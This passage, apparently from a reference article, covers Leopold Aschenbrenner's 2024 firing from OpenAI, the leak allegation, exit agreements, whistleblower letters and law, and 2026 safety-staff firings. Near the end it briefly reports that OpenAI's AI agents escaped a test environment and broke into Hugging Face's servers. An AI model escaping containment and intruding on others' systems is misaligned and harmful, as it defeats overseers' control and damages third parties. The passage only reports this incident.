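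By Monday 20 November, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed the letter threatening mass resignations unless the board stepped down and Altman returned. Sutskever signed it too and publicly apologised for his part in the firing. Altman was back as chief executive two days later, with a mostly new board.

Aschenbrenner did not sign, despite what he described as pressure to do so. He objected that the letter did not call for an independent board, which he considered a basic part of corporate governance. He told Patel that by that Monday morning he thought the directors should probably resign, because they had lost too much credibility with the staff. Patel suggested that only about eight people had refused to sign. The count of 745 would leave 25 who had not signed, though more may have signed later. Aschenbrenner gave no number, but said that the most senior were "Andrej and Jan", meaning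 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, and Leike.

Aschenbrenner's refusal to sign may have made him look disloyal to Altman, but he was not simply following Sutskever, who had signed. Woo and Palazzolo, who reported Aschenbrenner's firing for The Information in April 2024, still described him as an ally of Sutskever. Altman had rejoined the board in March, after an investigation concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

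Aschenbrenner says he also pressed the leadership to keep OpenAI's public commitments, and asked whether building the core infrastructure for AGI with "authoritarian dictatorships" served the company's mission or the national interest. Before the board crisis, Altman had been seeking billions of dollars from Middle Eastern sovereign wealth funds for a chip venture. Aschenbrenner later asked Patel whether America or "a Middle Eastern dictator" would control such infrastructure. OpenAI has since set up OpenAI for Countries, a programme to work with foreign governments. In its document on the programme's security, OpenAI promised monitoring and auditing to keep access "tightly controlled".

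### His standing with colleagues

Aschenbrenner's persistence impressed some colleagues, such as Aaronson, but others remembered him as politically clumsy and sometimes arrogant, according to Goldman. He shared his views in private memos and also in a talk to the whole company, where a former employee first noticed him. The talk covered themes he later developed in *Situational Awareness*.

Goldman also reported a more serious allegation. Several researchers said that Aschenbrenner, at a holiday party, told Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, how many graphics processors (GPUs) OpenAI had. AI companies train their models on these chips, so the number would help an outsider estimate how large a model OpenAI could build. Two people said they had overheard the remark. Wang and Aschenbrenner both denied the exchange through spokespeople. Aschenbrenner's representative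 called the account "entirely false" and said that he often discussed trends in AI computing using public information. All the accusers were anonymous. Goldman reported that the alleged remark had nothing to do with his firing.

If the account Aschenbrenner gave Patel is right, his manner did not prevent him from being promoted. The timing he gave suggests the promotion came in late 2023 or early 2024, probably after the HR warning. He recalled Sutskever supporting it by saying something like "Leopold's amazing. We're lucky to have him." The promotion would suggest that the warning had not yet ruined his prospects at OpenAI. But with Sutskever absent after the board crisis, Aschenbrenner had lost his most powerful supporter there.

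## The dismissal of April 2024 and OpenAI's explanation

In April 2024 OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who co-wrote the weak-to-strong paper with him. The Information broke the news, citing one unnamed person who said both men were dismissed for allegedly leaking information. Its reporters said it was unclear what the two had leaked. Some later accounts say they leaked to journalists, but The Information did not say this when describing the allegation, and Aschenbrenner mentions sharing information only with fellow researchers.

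Izmailov had spent time on the safety team and by then was working on reasoning. He does not seem to have given his side in public, and OpenAI has not said what it accused him of. He is not known to have taken any complaint to the board, so if a single investigation led to both his firing and Aschenbrenner's, it is harder to see it as an attempt to remove one troublesome employee. But nobody has shown that the two cases were connected.

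### The investigation, as Aschenbrenner tells it

Nearly everything known about the investigation comes from Aschenbrenner's interview with Patel. He said it began with a chat with a lawyer that "quickly turned adversarial". The lawyer asked for his views on AI progress, how secure AGI should be and whether the government should be involved. The lawyer also asked whether he and the Superalignment team were loyal to the company, and what he had been doing during the board crisis. OpenAI then talked to a couple of his colleagues and fired him. He said it had gone through all his digital records from his time there, "and that's when they found the leak".

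Zvi called this a "fishing expedition", which fits if OpenAI questioned him first and then searched his files for something to use. But Aschenbrenner also said that OpenAI had accused him of being unforthcoming because he could not at first remember who had received the planning document, so somebody must have asked him about it, or about sharing ideas of that kind, before the company fired him. OpenAI may already have had the document when the lawyer questioned him. That would have given it good reason to ask about his outside contacts, though the questions about loyalty would still be odd.

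### The planning document

Aschenbrenner told Patel that when he and others pressed OpenAI to say what he had leaked, the company named only the planning document. He had written it in a day in 2023, brainstorming about the preparedness, safety and security measures the world would need on the way to AGI. He said that sending such work to outside researchers for feedback was "totally normal" at OpenAI at the time.

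Aschenbrenner said he had checked the document for sensitive material before sharing it. The internal version mentioned a future cluster, a large group of chips for training models, and he removed this from the outside copy. A link to internal slides remained, but the outsiders could not open it. He had shared the file as an ordinary Google Doc from his OpenAI email account, so he made little effort to hide what he was doing. He did not say that anyone else had reviewed the outside copy. If nobody had, he was relying on his own judgement of what OpenAI would consider confidential.

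When Aschenbrenner asked what confidential information the document contained, OpenAI pointed to a line that he described as being about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028 and not setting timelines for preparedness. He replied that the Superalignment team had already published a four-year planning horizon and that Altman said such things publicly "all the time". He thought "Jan", presumably Leike, had also mentioned it on a podcast a couple of weeks before the interview. That podcast came after the firing, so it is not evidence that the information was public in 2023.

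The dates fit the team's public goal. Aschenbrenner wrote the document a couple of months after the July 2023 announcement, and the team's four years run until July 2027. But OpenAI had set that deadline for solving a research problem, and said in the same announcement that it did not know how fast the technology would develop. If the document said that OpenAI was planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028, its readers learned when the company thought AGI might arrive, which is different from a deadline for research. Zvi overstated the match when he called the line the team's "official public mission". Transformer wrote that the four-year goal came from OpenAI's "Preparedness document", but Aschenbrenner was talking about the Superalignment announcement.

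The rest of the line may have mattered more to OpenAI. If Aschenbrenner wrote that the company was setting no timelines for preparedness, he was telling outsiders about a gap in its internal planning that was not in the public announcement. He did not address this part in the interview. He may only have been giving his opinion of what OpenAI ought to do, and nobody can tell without the document. Even on the least favourable reading, three researchers learned something about OpenAI's expectations and planning. The company has not publicly accused him of giving them model weights or training methods.

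According to Aschenbrenner, OpenAI also made two lesser charges. One was that he had been unforthcoming. He replied that the document was more than six months old and had not stuck in his memory because it was "such a non-issue". The other was that he had engaged on policy in a way OpenAI did not like. It cited a private message he had sent to a friendly colleague five or six months earlier, and his conversations with a couple of outside researchers, one of them at a think tank, about his view that AGI would become a government project. He told Patel that he had been discussing this view with lots of people in the field and had thought that doing so was well within OpenAI's norms.

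Aschenbrenner had since spoken to a few dozen former colleagues, and said their universal reaction was "that's insane". Zvi took this as confirmation that such conversations were normal at OpenAI. But the colleagues may have known only what Aschenbrenner told them, and he is the only source for their reaction. He accepted that OpenAI had no obligation to keep him. He thought it could reasonably have told him it no longer trusted him to "toe the company line" and parted with him on good terms.

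### Was it the leak or the memo?

Aschenbrenner told Patel that OpenAI had called the security memo a major reason for firing him and "the reason this is a firing and not a warning". When Patel asked whether the reason was that he had shared the memo with the board, Aschenbrenner said it was the warning he had received for it. By this account, OpenAI treated the planning document as a second offence.

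OpenAI's known reply came a month later, in the New York Times story that The Star also carried. Bourgeois, the company's spokesperson, said of the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised that "this did not lead to his separation". The firing has three main possible explanations, and the two statements rule out different ones.

| Explanation | What OpenAI told Aschenbrenner, by his account | What Bourgeois said |
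|---|---|---|
| OpenAI would have fired him for the leak alone | Ruled out | Fits |
| The leak prompted the firing, and the earlier warning raised the penalty | Fits best | Ruled out on a plain reading, but not on a narrow one |
| The leak was a pretext | Possible | Ruled out if the real motive was his security concerns, but not if it was his loyalty |

The narrow reading depends on separating his concerns from how he shared them. OpenAI could say that it welcomed the concerns and warned him only for going to the board, and that this warning later counted against him. Both statements would then be true, though Bourgeois's would be misleading. The Star's story does not quote her on the warning, the employee letter or the lawyer's questions about loyalty.

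Aschenbrenner's account does not prove that the leak was a pretext. If OpenAI had wanted to hide its anger about the memo, it would be unlikely to tell him that the memo was the deciding factor. The questions about loyalty and the board crisis are better evidence of a pretext, because they suggest that OpenAI was interested in more than the leaked document. According to the Times, Aschenbrenner argued that his dismissal was politically motivated.

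Some journalists have simplified what Aschenbrenner said. Transformer reported in its headline that he was fired "for raising security concerns to board", although the article also described the planning document and called the earlier incident a contributing factor. Goldman wrote that Aschenbrenner considered the memo "the real reason". But in the interview he called it "a major reason", and said OpenAI had cited it through the warning.

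Zvi went further than Aschenbrenner, writing that if the account was "true and complete", the leak was "at best a pretext" and OpenAI had apparently retaliated against a whistleblower. He also warned that nobody knew what was missing from the story or which parts might be inaccurate. This matters because one omitted fact about the document could justify OpenAI's decision. Zvi noted that OpenAI had gone more than a week without denying the claims, but Bourgeois's July statement weakened that point.

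Neither side has published the planning document or the HR warning, and no book, court filing or testimony up to late 2026 appears to have revealed them. Aschenbrenner declined to comment for Goldman's 2025 profile. She reported that some former colleagues suspected he had been preparing his essay and hedge fund while still at OpenAI, because he launched both so soon after leaving. OpenAI is not known to have given this as a reason for firing him.

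### The shares he turned down

OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an exit agreement that included a promise not to criticise the company. Aschenbrenner refused. His first shares had not yet vested, but he told Patel that OpenAI had offered him equity worth close to a million dollars if he signed. "Freedom is priceless," he said. Patel suggested that an employee who had signed could not have given the same interview, and Aschenbrenner said that was quite possibly true.

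Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned the same month, faced a harsher choice. He wrote that he stood to lose shares he had already earned if he did not sign within 60 days. He also refused, and OpenAI later restored his equity. Aschenbrenner thought it "pretty rough" to make vested equity depend on a promise of silence, but said a severance agreement might be different. His own offer was closer to severance, since OpenAI had no obvious duty to give him unvested shares.

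Zvi suspected that OpenAI had timed the firing to fall just before Aschenbrenner's shares vested so that it could use them to buy his silence. Aschenbrenner did not make that accusation, and there is no direct evidence for it. The shares were worth less to him than the headline figure, because he could have sold them only when OpenAI allowed it.

After the press exposed the agreements in May 2024, OpenAI told many former employees that it "does not intend to enforce" them, and released some from the promise outright. Zvi pointed out that a company can change its intentions. Another former employee, Jacob Hilton, wrote that under OpenAI's employment contracts, people could also have lost their vested shares if the company fired them for cause, which included breaching confidentiality. Until OpenAI withdrew that clause as well, a longer-serving employee fired over an accusation of leaking could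 have lost vested shares along with the job.

### The right-to-warn letter

Hilton and Kokotajlo were among 13 current and former employees of AI companies who published an open letter on 4 June 2024, the same week as Aschenbrenner's interview. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and six of those signed anonymously, including all four who still worked there. Aschenbrenner was not among the named signatories. The signatories argued that whistleblower laws mostly covered illegal acts, whereas many AI risks were not yet regulated.

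The signatories asked AI companies to stop forbidding criticism about risks and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also wanted companies to let staff voice such concerns publicly as long as staff protected trade secrets. Their most controversial request was that companies not retaliate against employees who published confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed".

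Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, thought this last request "obviously crazy". He agreed that whistleblowers needed some protection, but said the letter would let safety staff disclose secrets whenever they judged it right. He wrote that AI companies had long let employees talk openly about the dangers, with "just one red line", which was sharing confidential information. If safety staff crossed it, he argued, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had included her in discussions about product launches even though she might delay them, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her reply was about objecting inside the company, though, and did not address publishing its secrets. Zvi supported the other requests but thought this one went too far, writing that breaking confidentiality requires much stronger reasons.

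The letter would have helped Aschenbrenner with the security memo, since its signatories wanted employees to be able to take concerns to the board. It would have helped less with the planning document, which he had sent out for comment rather than as a last resort after other channels had failed. He and Achiam may not have disagreed about the red line, since Aschenbrenner's defence was that he had removed the sensitive material.

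### Would California law protect him now?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some AI employees new protection against retaliation. It took effect after Aschenbrenner's dismissal, but it would now cover a memo like his in some circumstances. According to the text on FindLaw, a legal reference site, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law's safety and transparency rules.

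The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow, covering only dangers of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. In FindLaw's text of the definitions, the model must also escape control, commit a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or help someone make a weapon of mass destruction. An employee who warned that China might steal model weights would therefore have to connect the theft to a disaster of this kind. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, notes that the definition leaves out cyberattacks that people direct. So if Aschenbrenner feared that a foreign government would use a stolen model for its own hacking, that fear would not count.

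An employee might do better to show that the company was breaking its own promises. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. If OpenAI promised particular security measures in its framework and failed to implement them, any employee who reported this to a suitable person would be protected. But for reports of catastrophic risk, the law covers only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks this probably includes most safety staff, but expects that courts may have to decide.

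The law allows an employee to report to anyone "with authority over the covered employee", which arguably includes the board, although it does not expressly name directors. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and share the reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, so a memo could reach the board without its author bypassing management. LawAI warns that companies could probably still work out who had written a report.

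If a case like Aschenbrenner's went to court, the employee would first have to show that a protected report was probably a contributing factor in the firing. The company would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. If the memo counted as a protected report and OpenAI had said what Aschenbrenner reports, he would have strong evidence that the memo contributed to his firing. OpenAI would have to show that it would have fired him over the planning document alone. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for each violation, but an employee can also sue for damages.

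California law would not protect sending the planning document to three outside researchers. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who said the state protects whistleblowers who go to the government or raise concerns internally. It does not protect disclosures to private outsiders or the press, and he thought it probably should not protect disclosures to outside AI safety groups.

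### The 2026 firings

Bullock was commenting on OpenAI's firing of three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the end of September 2026. In July the company had revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

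OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It denied that the firings were about "safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not publish the details.

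Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that each of the three posted a separate explanation on social media alongside a joint letter of 8 October. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, verbally, not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

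Later that month, OpenAI was reported to have checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety group Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Disappearing messages make it harder for a company to check what its staff have shared, but they do not show that anyone shared a secret. The three say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

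As in 2024, OpenAI fired safety staff over their handling of information and denied that their concerns were the reason. Balesni, like Aschenbrenner, says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. But Aschenbrenner admits sending out a particular document and disputes only whether it was confidential, whereas outsiders do not know exactly what OpenAI thinks the three researchers shared. Aschenbrenner also used a work account that the company could search, not disappearing messages. Korbak's official role required him to talk to an outside group. None of the three is known to have received an earlier warning for going to the board.

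Wang wrote that they were "not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances", but did not name anyone. On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked Altman in a letter what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for firing them. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, a question broad enough to include Aschenbrenner.
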